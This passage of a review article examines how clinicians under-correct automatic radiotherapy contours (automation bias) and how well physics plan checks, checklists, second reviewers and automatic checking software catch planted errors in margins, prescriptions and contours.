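These results suggest that an edit is worth the time when the error is large compared with the margin, lies on the target or on an organ beside it, and is likely to recur. A 2 mm wobble in the contour of a thigh bone meets none of these conditions, and in a bladder patient the target moves while the clinician smooths the contour.

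However, Zhang's and Moazzezi's teams both compared the automatic contours with clinicians' edited versions of them. Any part of an error that the editor left in place appears in both versions, so the comparison doesn't measure it. If the software draws an edge 10 mm from its true position and the editor moves it 3 mm closer, the measured error is 3 mm. The harm from unedited contours could therefore be greater than these studies found, depending on how completely clinicians correct what they see.

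### Thirteen physicians and three starting contours

If reviewers correct contours fully, the contour they start from should not affect the final one. Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, measured whether it does at University Hospital Essen, using scans from patients with bladder cancer.

Each case had two cone-beam scans from one treatment session, the first taken before planning and the second after it. The first scan carried an approved target contour. The physician viewed the scans side by side and had to correct a copy of that contour on the second scan until it enclosed the same anatomy. The team made the copy in three ways: deformable registration guided by the bladder and rectum contours, a hybrid method that also used image brightness, and direct copying of the target without changing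 its shape.

The researchers searched 213 treatment sessions for places where the two deformable methods put the edge of the target more than 5 mm apart. They chose 13 of these places, in ten cases, as test segments. Each was a patch of the target's surface between 1 and 25 square centimetres, close to a landmark such as the pubic bone or a calcification in the prostate. The team used the landmark to line up the two scans locally and copy the original edge across. This gave a reference position that did not depend on anyone's edits to the second scan.

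Thirteen physicians took part, with six months to more than four years of experience. Each attended three sessions of up to 100 minutes within three months and corrected ten cases in each. Every physician was meant to see all ten cases in all three versions, in random order and without knowing the patient or the method. Because the design compares each physician's own final contours on the same image, differences between them are hard to attribute to the physician's skill or the quality of the scan.

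For each physician and segment, the team compared the contours from the two deformable methods before and after correction. In 151 of 169 comparisons (89%), the contour that started further from the reference edge was still further away after correction. If the starting contour had no lasting influence, this should have happened about half the time. The observed 89% is far above that, although the 95% confidence interval of 84% to 94% is probably too narrow because it treats the comparisons as independent when they involve only 13 segments.

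The physicians did notice the larger errors. They moved the worse contour further than the better one in 119 of the 169 comparisons, but usually not far enough to make up the difference.

### How much of the error remained

To find out how much error was left, the team plotted each segment's distance from the reference edge after correction against its distance before, counting inward and outward errors with opposite signs. The fitted line was approximately

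error after correction = 0.70 × error before correction

A slope of 0 would mean that physicians ended up in the same place wherever they started, and a slope of 1 would mean that all of the starting error remained. On average, 70% of the starting error remained.

The slope ranged from 0.43 to 1.03 between physicians. If the software draws the edge 10 mm from its true position, the average physician leaves it 7.0 mm away, the best leaves it 4.3 mm away, and the one with the steepest slope leaves it 10.3 mm away. That last figure is statistically indistinguishable from 10 mm, so this physician's edits brought the segments no closer to their true position on average, though he may have made many of them. Individual results also scattered around the fitted line with a standard deviation of 2 mm, so a physician with an average slope could leave anything from about 3 to 11 mm of a 10 mm error.

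Experience helped a little. Compared with physicians who had contoured for less than two years, slopes were about 0.13 lower for those with two to four years of experience and 0.12 lower for those with more than four. For a 10 mm error, that is an improvement of just over 1 mm, while the best and worst individuals differed by 6 mm. Seniority is therefore a poor guide to who corrects well, and a clinic would learn more by testing each reviewer on displaced contours in an emulator.

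*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience made more difference. When the suggested reading was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and it still fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

### What the margin covers

An error that survives review matters only if it leaves tissue without enough dose. Guberina and colleagues calculated the equivalent uniform dose to the tissue that the contour had wrongly left out, using the method that was the worse of the two in 11 of the 13 segments. Before correction, with a 3 mm margin, this dose fell below 95% of the prescription in 38% of the segments. After correction, the shares were:

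- 23% with a 3 mm margin
- 15% with a 5 mm margin
- 8% with a 7 mm margin

These percentages amount to three, two and one of the 13 segments. They are also for a consensus contour that the team computed from all 13 physicians' edits, and one physician working alone could do worse.

The corrected contours still missed a median of 1.4% of the target. If that tissue received 90% of the dose and the rest received all of it, the equivalent uniform dose for the whole target would still be 99.5%. If it received 80%, the equivalent uniform dose would be about 96%. The harm over a whole course also depends on whether the error stays in the same place. Guberina and colleagues point out that errors scattered at random over the target would partly cancel from one fraction to the next, but a systematic error, like the missing top of the prostate in Moazzezi's patient, would not.

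### Whether the physicians were wrong to stay close

The 70% figure applies to difficult segments, which the team selected because two algorithms disagreed there by more than 5 mm, so at least one of them was substantially wrong. Over the rest of the target, the algorithms differed by a median of only 1.8 mm, so the figure does not mean that 70% of a typical contour is wrong after review. However, the difficult segments are the ones clinics need reviewers for.

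Haste is an unlikely explanation, because the 100-minute limit allowed ten minutes per case, about twice the average time the Alabama clinic spent reviewing and editing the target, and no patient was waiting. On a real treatment day, physicians might correct less, because they have less time and a correction delays the plan, or more, because the contour will have consequences for a patient they know. The experiment cannot show which effect is larger.

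The reference edge could be slightly wrong. An error in it would affect the distances both before and after correction, making them look more alike and pushing the slope towards 1. The team also measured the gap between the two methods' contours over the rest of the target surface, which required no reference. After the physicians had corrected both contours, the gap was still about 75% of its original size. Many of those gaps were too small to be worth closing, so this result is weak evidence of bias, but it confirms that the final contour depended on the starting one.

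It can be sensible to stay near the machine's contour when the image is unclear. Suppose the software's edge is typically off by 2 mm, and a physician who reads the edge from a blurred scan is typically off by 3 mm. If the two errors are unrelated, the best estimate is a weighted average of the two positions, and the weight on the software's edge should be

3² / (3² + 2²) = 0.69

This is almost exactly the average slope in Essen. On a clear scan, where the physician's own reading is off by only 1 mm, the weight should fall to 0.2.

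So a physician who could not see the edge well, and had learned that the software was usually close, could leave 70% of an error in place without being careless. This defence is only partly convincing, because the physicians had the original contour on the neighbouring scan and a landmark near each test segment, and one of them removed 57% of the error while looking at the same images as the others. Habitually trusting the software does little harm over most of the contour, but it fails in the few places where the software is badly wrong.

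The Essen experiment had no round in which the physicians drew the target themselves, so it cannot show whether they would have been more accurate without the software.

### When reviewers agree on the wrong edge

In *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* (Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues, 2025), two oncologists in Iran, each with more than ten years of experience, outlined the prostate and nearby organs by hand on planning scans from 15 patients. They did this twice, at least two weeks apart. The researchers told them there were 30 patients so that they would not recognise the repeats. Two months later, the oncologists edited automatic contours of the same patients, again twice. A panel of one radiologist and two prostate oncologists then agreed on reference contours. The team added another ten patients for the comparison with the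 reference.

The Dice coefficients for the target were as follows.

| Target contour | First oncologist and reference | Second oncologist and reference | The two oncologists with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic, unedited | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1 (same contour) |
| Automatic, then edited | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Drawn by hand | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

Editing made the automatic contour more accurate, but both oncologists were more accurate when they drew the target from scratch. They agreed with each other more when they edited than when they drew from scratch. Agreement is perfect with the unedited contour because everyone has the same one, but that contour is the least accurate of the three.

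For example, suppose two oncologists draw an edge by hand, one 3 mm outside the true position and the other 3 mm inside it, so their edges are 6 mm apart. Now suppose both start from an automatic edge 6 mm inside the true position, and one moves it outwards by 1 mm and the other by 2 mm. Because they shared a starting point, their edges are only 1 mm apart, but they are 5 mm and 4 mm from the true position.

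The loss of accuracy did not affect every organ. For the bladder and thigh bones, which have clear borders, the edited contours matched the reference about as well as the hand-drawn ones or slightly better. The score for the rectum fell from 0.84 to 0.81 for the first oncologist and stayed at 0.86 for the second.

The evidence is limited. The differences for the target are small, with p-values of 0.030 and 0.045, and the team tested many organs and measures without correcting for the number of tests. It is unclear from the paper whether the two oncologists also sat on the reference panel, which would favour their hand-drawn contours. But they always drew by hand first and edited the machine's contours later, so any benefit from practice should have favoured the edited contours.

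Arjmandi and colleagues offer two possible explanations, automation bias and deliberate choice. An experienced oncologist may decide that a contour is good enough and that another five minutes would not change the treatment. The experiment did not record the oncologists' reasons or how long they took, so it cannot distinguish between them.

Their dose results also show how easily a contour error can go unnoticed. For nine patients per oncologist, the team calculated the dose that a plan made for the reference contours would deliver to the other contours. The edited targets appeared better covered than the hand-drawn ones, although they matched the reference less well, because they were too small in the middle of the prostate and so fitted more easily inside the high-dose region. When the team made a new plan for each set of contours, the differences in target coverage disappeared. However,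 each new plan was scored against the contours it was made for, as Ethos does. It would be more useful to know the dose that a plan made for the edited contour delivers to the reference prostate.

The distinction between agreement and accuracy matters for much of the published evidence on automatic contouring. Darby, Kilgour and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-observer variability in radiotherapy contouring with the use of autocontouring software*, reviewed 25 studies of edited automatic contours, nearly all of which reported closer agreement between clinicians. Darby and colleagues warn that greater consistency does not guarantee greater accuracy, and they found that only the Iranian study had explicitly assessed automation bias. In one of the reviewed studies, Pang and colleagues found that agreement on the brachial plexus, the bundle of nerves that runs to the arm, rose from 0.33 with manual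 contours to almost 0.9 with edited ones. This was probably because the clinicians accepted roughly what the software had drawn, rather than because they had all become better at identifying the nerves.

In an Italian study, *Clinical Use of a Commercial Artificial Intelligence-Based Software for Autocontouring*, Hoque, Pirrone and colleagues (2023) found that the automatic contour of the brachial plexus hardly overlapped with the manual one (Dice coefficient 0.11 to 0.13). Oncologists who reviewed the automatic contour without seeing the manual one left it almost unchanged, with a Dice coefficient of 0.92 to 0.93 between the original and reviewed versions. The manual contour was not necessarily correct, but at least one of the two was badly wrong and an expert had accepted it.

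### What might reduce the remaining error

Better starting contours are the remedy with the most direct support. In the Essen experiment, the same physicians working on the same images finished closer to the true edge when they started closer to it. If the slope of 0.70 holds, software that reduces the starting error from 10 mm to 5 mm will leave the average physician with an error of 3.5 mm, which is less than the best physician left when starting from 10 mm. Clinics can influence the starting contour by choosing the influencers and deciding which targets the software may deform. If the automatic target is badly wrong on the first day, as it was for Moazzezi's patient, they can also return to the scheduled plan or stop adapting.

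A reviewer who drew the important parts before seeing the machine's version would have her own judgment to defend. The Iranian results support this idea indirectly, because the hand-drawn targets were more accurate, but neither that experiment nor the one in Essen tested a combination of the two methods. Drawing everything by hand would take too long with a patient on the couch. Schmidt and colleagues found that editing automatic contours took about 60% less time than drawing them. A reviewer could instead mark only the top and bottom of the target and one or two doubtful edges on the bare scan, then display the software's contour and look for differences. This would take perhaps a minute and would focus on the places where pelvic contours are most often wrong.

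A second reader helps less than one might expect if both readers start from the same contour. Guberina and colleagues computed a consensus from all 13 physicians, and its slope of 0.62 was not significantly better than the average of 0.70. Combining the edits smoothed out individual differences, but the starting contour biased everyone in the same direction. A second reader who starts from the first reader's corrected contour might do more. If each reader left 70% of the error they were given, a 10 mm error would shrink to 7 mm and then to 4.9 mm. The Essen team did not test readers in sequence.

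In the MRI prostate study, two observers reviewed 120 contours that therapists had already adapted. One changed 60 and the other 58, including 50 that both changed, so they seem to have seen many of the same faults. But most of the changes were small, and without an independent reference the study can't show how much error they removed or how much both observers left uncorrected. Software that flags suspect contours could direct an observer to the right slice, but someone would still have to move the edge far enough.

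Larger margins can compensate for errors that no one notices. The Essen team calculated their effect, but only for 13 segments and not in treated patients. Of the three margins compared, 7 mm was the smallest at which more than 90% of the corrected segments received an adequate dose. Guberina and colleagues recommend that the margin include an allowance for errors that reviewers leave uncorrected. They estimate that online adaptation could shrink the part of a bladder margin that covers day-to-day changes in anatomy to about 70% of its usual size, provided that the test segments represent the whole target. If that part were usually 10 mm, it would become 7 mm. A clinic that cut it to 3 mm would be relying on its reviewers to remove 70% of the error, whereas the physicians in Essen removed 30%. Reviewers may also edit less over time, which would require a larger margin.

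## Checking the finished plan and the data entered for it

A margin can compensate for the contour errors that reviewers leave uncorrected only if the software applies the margin the clinic intended. Someone enters the margin and the prescription before the first session, and every later plan depends on both. In conventional radiotherapy, the main chance to catch a mistake in either is the physics plan check, in which a medical physicist reviews the finished plan before treatment starts. Researchers have planted known errors in automatic plans to see how many this check finds.

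### What the check covers and how much fits into a session

The physicist confirms that the plan is for the right patient and uses the right scan, that the dose and number of fractions match the prescription, and that the margins follow the clinic's protocol. She also judges whether the target gets enough dose and whether the organs at risk stay within their limits. She checks the normalisation, which scales the whole dose distribution to the prescribed level, because a scaling error can make a well-shaped dose 5% too high everywhere.

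*Early detection of potential errors during patient treatment planning* cites a 2009 estimate that a patient's path from first consultation to treatment has about 270 steps, around 100 of them in planning. The physicist has to move between several programs and often compares values by hand. In *Optimizing efficiency and safety in external beam radiotherapy*, manual checks averaged 21.7 minutes per plan, and checks aided by an automatic tool averaged 11.1. The Alabama clinic's staff, by contrast, spent an average of 5.8 minutes reviewing and choosing the plan in an adaptive session.

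A full check therefore takes longer than a typical session allows, so a clinic has to decide which items to check beforehand. On Ethos, that choice depends mainly on when each item enters the system.

| Item | Where it comes from | What staff can check during the session |
|---|---|---|
| Prescription and clinical goals | Staff enter them before the first session | Whether the goals on the screen match the written prescription |
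| Margin | Staff enter it before the first session | Whether the PTV looks plausible, but hardly its exact distance from the CTV on every side |
| Patient and scan | Therapists confirm them at every session | The patient's identity, the image quality and whether the scan covers the target |
| Target coverage and organ doses | The software computes them at every session | The dose display and the list of goals, which are only as good as the contours |
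| Dose level and machine output | The software computes them at every session | The maximum dose, the monitor units and the second dose calculation |

An error in either of the first two rows repeats at every session and becomes harder to suspect, because each plan looks like the one before. The best time to look for it is before the first session, when no patient is waiting.

### How a plan can meet every goal with the wrong margin

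Suppose a clinic's protocol requires a 6 mm margin around the prostate and someone enters 3 mm. The software expands the CTV by 3 mm, labels the result the PTV and adjusts the beam until this smaller volume gets its dose. The plan meets the goals for target coverage because they refer to the same small volume, and no goal covers the missing 3 mm of tissue. The bladder and rectum may even get less dose than usual because the target is smaller.

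Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, measured the effect in automatic prostate plans with margins of 3 mm on all sides. The protocol required 4 mm behind the prostate and seminal vesicles, 6 mm around the rest of them, and 5 mm around the lymph nodes. The team calculated the dose that at least 98% of each PTV receives, first for the PTV that the software had used and then for the one it should have used. These are the medians:

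| Target | Goal (Gy) | With the margin entered (Gy) | With the protocol's margin (Gy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate | 57.0 | 59.0 | 56.2 |
| Seminal vesicles | 44.65 | 46.2 | 43.6 |
| Pelvic lymph nodes | 44.65 | 44.9 | 41.8 |

The plans met every goal in the third column and missed every goal in the fourth. The missing dose is in the margin around the prostate, not in the prostate, so a patient whose prostate stays exactly where it was contoured might be unaffected. The harm comes on days when the prostate moves or the contour is wrong. In an adaptive clinic, entering a margin of 3 mm instead of 5 mm would remove 40% of the allowance for movement and contouring error.

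Reviewers who check only a list of goals can also miss errors in the position of the dose. Most goals come from a dose-volume histogram, a graph of how much of an organ receives each dose. Baroudi, Brock and colleagues (2023) point out in *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* that this graph doesn't show where in the organ the dose falls, so two different plans can produce nearly the same graph. Reviewers have to look at the dose on the scan to find a hot spot in a bad place.

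### Five physicists and 20 automatic plans

Court and colleagues tested whether a physicist would notice a wrong margin. They used a prototype of the Radiation Planning Assistant, software from MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston for clinics in low- and middle-income countries. Staff fill in a request form with the targets, prescription and margins, and the software does the contouring and planning.

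The team made plans for 20 prostate patients, half of them with difficult anatomy. Five plans were faulty. Three had only the 3 mm margin, one had only a prescription of 66 Gy instead of 60, and one had both errors. Five physicists, with three months to ten years of experience, reviewed the plans in two batches of ten. They had the clinic's protocol and the prescriptions but not the request forms, because the team assumed many reviewers never open such documents. Nobody told them the study was about margins.

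The physicists did fairly well on prescriptions and never queried a correct one. The paper gives a detection rate of 80%, but this does not match its counts for the two batches. Four of the five physicists (80%) caught the wrong prescription in the first batch and three caught the one in the second, which makes 7 out of 10, or 70%. The text mentions two wrong prescriptions in the second batch, although the list of cases contains only one. If there were two and three physicists caught both, the overall rate could be from 67% to 80%, depending on how many of the other two caught one.

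The physicists did much worse at checking margins. Two never commented on them and missed all four errors. The other three caught all four but wrongly flagged 14, 11 and 6 of the 16 plans with correct margins, giving specificities of 13%, 31% and 63%.

Catching every error is weak evidence of skill if a reviewer flags nearly every plan. The first of these physicists flagged 18 of the 20 plans, and someone who picked 18 at random would include all four faulty ones 63% of the time. The second flagged 15, for which the chance is 28%. The third flagged ten, for which the chance is 4%, and only this result gave reasonable evidence that the physicist could tell a wrong margin from a right one. If one plan in 100 had a wrong margin, even this physicist would query about 37 sound plans for each faulty one.

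Two of the three had measured the margins by hand, which is awkward because a margin surrounds the target in three dimensions. The third had rebuilt the expansion in RayStation, the planning system used for the review, but the Radiation Planning Assistant makes its expansions in Eclipse. Court and colleagues suggest that two such systems should agree to within about 1 mm. The planted error behind the prostate was only 1 mm, no larger than the normal disagreement between programs. Elsewhere around the prostate it was 3 mm, which is easier to measure.

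In the second batch, the name of each PTV ended in "StandardMargin" or "NonStandardMargin", but the physicists' results were no better overall. The team then added a reference outline 5 mm outside each CTV to the first ten plans and asked for another review. Specificity still did not improve, perhaps partly because a correct prostate PTV should extend 1 mm beyond the outline in most directions and stop 1 mm short of it at the back. One physicist who had ignored margins before did start to flag them in this round, but only after learning that they were an issue.

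The physicists reported poor contours, unmet dose limits and a hip implant whose density nobody had corrected, so they were not careless. But with five reviewers from one hospital, the rates are very uncertain. Three out of five is compatible with anything from about 15% to 95% of physicists checking margins at all. Court and colleagues argue that a larger study would be unlikely to change their conclusion. They are probably right as far as the claim that clinics cannot rely on this check, since it is unreliable if even a few reviewers skip an item.

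### Checking the number instead of the shape

A reviewer can compare the 3 mm on the request form with the 6 mm in the protocol without a measuring tool. Court and colleagues withheld the form to imitate what they believe happens in practice, so their experiment does not show whether wrong margins are hard to catch this way. They prefer to address the error when margins are entered, with default margins and a warning to anyone who changes them.

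Manual entry also limits what later checks can achieve. *Improving treatment plan evaluation with automation* reports that errors in the reference dose fell by 67% after a clinic introduced a plan-checking program. Prescription errors remained common because staff still copied the values from one document into another.

In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, Nealon, Douglas and colleagues (2023) asked four radiation oncology residents (doctors in specialist training) to compare request forms for the Radiation Planning Assistant with the patients' prescriptions. Each resident checked ten patients' forms, two of which had planted errors. All four noticed a wrong dose, but two missed a wrong choice of lymph nodes in a patient with head and neck cancer. The residents said the form packed the choices into a dense list where mistakes were easy to overlook.

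The team rearranged the list by side of the body and tried it on five new residents, who caught both errors. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because even if the new layout made no difference, both misses would fall in the first group of four about one time in six.

### What a checklist adds

An earlier experiment with the same software used a wider range of errors. Nealon, Court and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of a checklist*, gave eight physicists ten automatic plans for cancers of the cervix, chest wall, and head and neck. Five plans had errors:

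- treatment of the wrong side of the body
- a wrong isocentre, the point around which the machine rotates
- poor coverage of the target
- wrong normalisation
- a misplaced reference point

The physicists first reviewed the plans in their usual way and found 27 of the 40 errors (68%). After a two-week break, they reviewed ten new plans with a checklist and found 35 of 40 (88%), a statistically significant improvement.

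The checklist may not account for all of the improvement. The physicists all worked without it first, so by the second round they had already practised on ten plans and knew the software's reports better. This order effect would have raised the second score even if the checklist had been useless. The second set of plans could also have been slightly easier, although the team tried to give it a similar mix of errors. Separating these explanations would have required half of the physicists to start with the checklist.

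The first version of the checklist had 90 items covering the whole plan check, and 80% of the physicists said it was too long. Much of it repeated the recommendations of Task Group 275, an American expert group whose advice already shapes routine plan checks. The team cut the list to 18 items that focus on what the automatic system produces, including every item tied to a known failure of automatic planning. Physicists would use the shorter list in addition to their normal check.

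The team tested the short checklist on 14 physics residents, randomly assigning each to work with or without it to avoid the order effect. The eight residents without the checklist found 21 of 40 errors (53%), while the six with it found 21 of 30 (70%). The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). If the individual results are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 5 percentage points to a gain of 40. The groups were unequal because some residents assigned to the checklist dropped out. If the less diligent ones left, that alone would have raised the checklist group's detection rate.

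The two experiments together make it likely that a checklist helps, but they do not show how much. No one has yet tested the short list with experienced physicists.

Results for individual errors suggest that a checklist can remind reviewers to make a check but cannot supply the knowledge needed to recognise an error. The share of physicists who noticed the wrong normalisation rose from 25% without the list to 75% with it. They knew how to check normalisation and presumably needed a reminder. For the error in target coverage, the physicists improved from 50% to 100%, but none of the eight residents without the list and only one of the six with it found the error. Nealon and colleagues suggest that the residents lacked the experience to recognise targets made up of lymph node regions, which are hard to see on a scan.

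The checklist did not seem to take extra time. Most participants in both experiments estimated that they needed less than 30 minutes per plan, with or without it, but nobody timed them.

### Noticing an error and approving it anyway

The 2023 hazard test gives reason to be cautious about relying on ticked items. Five radiation therapists each reviewed 15 CT scans before the software used them for planning. Three scans had planted errors: part of the patient cut off by the edge of the image, a wrong upper border for the treatment field, and a wrong isocentre. The therapists believed they were evaluating how easy the software was to use, and the researchers asked them to voice any concerns as they worked.

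Before approving a scan, each therapist had to answer six yes-or-no questions, including whether the isocentre was right and the field of view was large enough. A single "no" would have stopped the scan from going forward. Four therapists handled all three errors correctly. The fifth named every error aloud and clearly understood the risk, but was distracted by things in the room and approved all the scans.

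The therapists' comments suggest that they noticed all 15 planted errors, but they still approved three, so they stopped 12 (80%). The paper's table gives an average of 87% because it credits the distracted therapist with one detection. The abstract gives 83% without explaining the difference.

The questions worked as a short compulsory checklist, but what the therapist clicked still did not reflect what they had seen. The therapist rated their confidence that they had done the task correctly at 5 out of 5. We cannot tell from one case how often such lapses happen, but the conditions for them are common in an adaptive session, where several people talk, the software is computing and the patient may need attention. A colleague who hears someone name an error can ask whether they have rejected the plan, whereas a log of approvals would show only that the therapist had answered every question.

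### Whether a second check catches what the first missed

Older studies of conventional treatment show that one check is not enough. In *Quality control quantification (QCQ)*, Ford, Terezakis and colleagues analysed incidents that staff at two academic clinics had logged between 2007 and 2010. Nealon and colleagues report that physics plan review detected 63% of the errors in that study, and that combining it with other checks detected 97%. The other checks included review by doctors and therapists, and portal dosimetry, in which an imaging panel on the machine measures the beam. Nealon and colleagues also cite a study by Gopan and colleagues, in which physics checks found 67% of 113 errors.

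Group review has similar limits. In a study cited by Baroudi et al., 45% of simulated errors got through chart rounds, the meetings where colleagues review one another's plans. The researchers thought the time spent on each plan, and whether it came up early or late in the meeting, affected the result.

These rates come from different kinds of evidence. Ford's team used logged incidents, which leave out errors nobody noticed, so the true rates may be lower. The chart-rounds study used simulated errors, so the number to find was known, but they may be easier or harder to find than real ones.

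If a first check finds 67% of errors, the combined rate depends on how the second performs on the errors that are left:

combined rate = 67% + 33% × (share of the remaining errors that the second check finds)

If one check finds 67% of the errors and a second, independent check finds 67% of the rest, together they find 89%. If the second reviewer relies on the first and finds only a third of the remaining errors, the total is 78%, and if she signs without looking, it stays at 67%.

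The total can fall short of 89% even when neither reviewer relies on the other, because some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose half of all errors are easy and any reviewer finds 97% of them, while the other half are hard and any reviewer finds 37%. Each reviewer still averages 67%, but two independent reviewers will together find almost all the easy errors and only 60% of the hard ones, for a total of 80%. In the checklist study, all eight residents without the list missed the same error in target coverage, so pairing them up would not have caught it. Similarly, a second physicist in Houston would not have caught a wrong margin if both reviewers were among those who never looked at margins.

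Some errors are impossible to detect with a given check. *Combining automatic plan integrity check (APIC) with standard plan document* reports that a physics chart check is only 60% effective even if the physicist performs it perfectly. Repeating the same check cannot raise that figure. The 97% in Ford's analysis implies that the additional checks together found about 92% of the errors that physics review had missed, which is plausible because they looked at different things. A beam measurement can reveal a fault that the planning software does not show, and a doctor may notice that the plan treats the wrong lymph nodes.

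Reviewers also often rely on other people's work. In the 2023 hazard test, the team deleted ten slices from a target contour for cervical cancer and asked physicists to approve the contours before planning. In the final version of the test, nobody noticed the gaps. Several physicists said that contouring was not part of their job and that they felt uncomfortable questioning the software's output or the doctors' judgement. They also tended to see the approval as a way to move the plan along, not as a check. Nealon and colleagues concluded that the clinic should not count this step as a safeguard for contours and that oncologists must review the contours before final approval.

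The 97% is a poor guide to adaptive treatment. Staff cannot measure the day's plan with the panel or a phantom before treating, and the doctor, physicist and therapist may all be looking at the same screen. A clinic can still make their checks partly independent by giving them different material. Before the first session, one person could compare the entered prescription and margins with the protocol, without seeing the plan, while another examines the dose without knowing what the first has found. This should work better than having both do the same general review, although none of the studies described here compared the two.

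### When the plan is for a real patient

Reviewers in these experiments knew that nobody would receive the plans they approved. McIntosh, Conroy and colleagues tested whether that matters at the Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto. They asked radiation oncologists to choose between a human plan and a machine plan for each of 100 patients with prostate cancer, without telling them which was which. The study did not plant errors in the plans.

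UHN's *AI outperforms humans in creating cancer treatments but do doctors trust it* (2021) reports that oncologists chose the machine plan in 83% of cases when patients had already finished treatment and the choice had no consequences, but in 61% when the choice would determine the patient's treatment. The overall figure, 72%, is halfway between the two, which suggests groups of about 50 patients each. If so, the 95% confidence interval for the drop of 22 percentage points runs from about 5 to 39.

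Thomas Purdie, one of the researchers, suggests that doctors may judge differently when they feel that a patient's care is at stake. That may well be true, but it does not explain why the oncologists preferred the machine plans less often in the second group, since they did not know which plans were machine-made. Perhaps they looked more closely at details on which the human plans were stronger, or guessed where some of the plans came from. The human plans in the second group could also have been better. Because the two groups contained different patients, the study cannot isolate the effect of responsibility. Even with real patients waiting for treatment, oncologists preferred the machine plan more often than not.

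After the hospital began using machine plans for most of its prostate patients, researchers there tried the approach on brain tumours. In *A Prospective Study of Machine Learning-Assisted Radiotherapy Planning*, Tsang, Tsui and colleagues (2024) showed oncologists one machine plan and one or two human plans for each of 61 patients about to start treatment. Machine plans made up 34.5% of the plans on offer and 36.1% of those chosen, almost the same as random choice would produce. When the oncologists guessed which plan came from the machine, they were right about half the time, against the 34.5% expected by chance. The difference was not statistically significant, but the blinding may have been imperfect.

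Results elsewhere vary. In *Parallel/Opposed* (Cardenas, Harms and Wang, 2026), a published debate on how much human intervention automatic planning should involve, Harms says that several studies found doctors' preference for machine plans fell by a few percentage points between testing and clinical use. Cardenas replies with a blinded study by Hansen and colleagues, in which doctors chose the automatic plan for 29 of 30 patients with head and neck cancer. Harms also cites a breast cancer study by Bakx and colleagues, in which planners adjusted 35% of the machine plans that had already met every goal. Staff who are responsible for a real plan may look beyond a list of passed goals, at least when they have time.

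Preference is an imprecise measure of review quality because doctors disagree about which plan is better. In *Clinical evaluation of two AI models for automated breast cancer plan generation*, two oncologists almost never preferred the machine plans, while two others often did. Baroudi and colleagues cite a study in which three physicians chose between 20 pairs of head and neck plans and all agreed on only half of them, compared with the quarter expected by chance. Errors in margins or prescriptions can be judged against a correct answer, but nobody has repeated the Toronto comparison with such errors.

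It is therefore hard to predict how the detection rates from Houston would change in a clinic. Responsibility for a patient might make reviewers more careful. But a quarter of the plans in the margin study and half of those in the checklist study were faulty, and a physicist who expects errors probably searches harder than one who has seen a hundred sound plans in a row.

None of these seeded-error tests imposed the time limits of an adaptive session. The residents in the checklist study had a month to review ten plans, and the physicists who found 68% of errors without a checklist and 88% with one had no time limit. In an adaptive session, staff have fewer items to check, but only about six minutes to check them, and the plan is created after the patient lies down.

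## Designing alerts and automatic checks

Software can compare a prescription with a plan, or find a missing slice in a contour, within seconds. It could do some of the checks that staff have no time for in an adaptive session. Its warnings help only if they identify real errors, appear while someone can still correct them, and make staff consider the problem before dismissing the warning. A clinic has to choose what to check, how abnormal a result must be to trigger a warning, when to show the warning, how to word it, and whether staff can continue without resolving it.

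### What to check

The simplest checks apply fixed rules to the values that staff enter. The Radiation Planning Assistant accepts only numbers within a set range, which should stop large typing errors. But the wrong 3 mm margin in the Houston experiment was within the range, so the software accepted it. Other programs compare two records of the same plan but cannot detect a wrong dose copied into both.

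*Development and evaluation of an automated report-based chart checking tool* (Semeniuk and Wroe, 2026) describes a program of this second kind. The program checks more than fifty items in the planning system and the patient's record in about ten seconds. The team ran it on 463 clinical plans before the physicist's check and found at least one error in 48.6% of them. They also ran it on 159 other plans that physicists had already approved, and found errors in 37.1%.

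Most of the errors were minor, such as an imaging schedule that did not match the prescription, but five plans had to be remade. The two percentages come from different plans, so they do not show how much the physicists caught. They also depend on what the program counts as an error. When the team added a check on imaging schedules, the share of plans with errors rose from about 25% to about 55%. People still have to judge the quality of the contours and whether the plan does what the doctor intended.

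A second dose calculation can reveal a computing error, but it starts from the same contours and tissue densities as the first and repeats any error in them. If both programs use equivalent machine models, as at UCLA, they can also produce the same wrong dose.

Comparing a new plan with past plans can reveal a sudden change. *Online adaptive radiotherapy and dose delivery accuracy* explains that UCLA's software compares the ratio of target volumes and also the beam-on time multiplied by the area of the beam opening, a rough measure of the total radiation delivered. This comparison misses errors present from the start, such as a wrong margin in the reference plan.

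The newest checks use models that have learned what contours normally look like. Dronne, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Image-Conditioned Diffusion Models for Quality Assurance of Organ-at-Risk Segmentations in Radiotherapy*, had two models reconstruct head and neck contours, then looked for where the reconstructions differed from the originals. Both models detected some simulated errors, and the one that also used the scan located subtle errors more consistently. Such a model can still miss a contour that has a normal shape but follows the wrong edge. It may also repeat the contouring software's mistakes if it learned from the same contours or uses the same streaked scan.

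### Nine errors in Heidelberg

The best evidence from treated patients comes from Heidelberg University Hospital, where staff used an MRIdian radiotherapy machine. The clinic's risk analysis had identified errors that the manufacturer's second dose calculation would not catch. *Quality assurance for on-table adaptive magnetic resonance guided radiation therapy* (Rippke, Schrenk and colleagues, 2022) describes a program written to look for these errors. The program compares each adapted plan with the original and checks the contours for gaps. It takes less than a minute and runs during the dose calculation, so it does not prolong the session.

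In 2020, the program checked 362 adapted sessions and found errors in nine (2.5%) that required staff to change the plan:

- In four sessions, staff had edited the wrong target or applied the margins incorrectly.
- In four, someone had accidentally deleted slices of a contour, three times in a target and once in the bowel.
- In one, a beam opening of 0.66 square centimetres would have delivered 302.6 monitor units, too much radiation through too small a gap to be reliable.

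The second dose calculation showed nothing unusual for any of the nine errors the program caught. Nobody knows how many errors the program missed, or how many of those nine the staff would have noticed without it.

The program also raised many false alarms. It found gaps in the contours of 57 plans, but only four were accidental. In 143 acceptable plans, it flagged a structure whose volume had changed by more than 30%. Raising that limit to 50% would have reduced the number of flagged sessions to 85.

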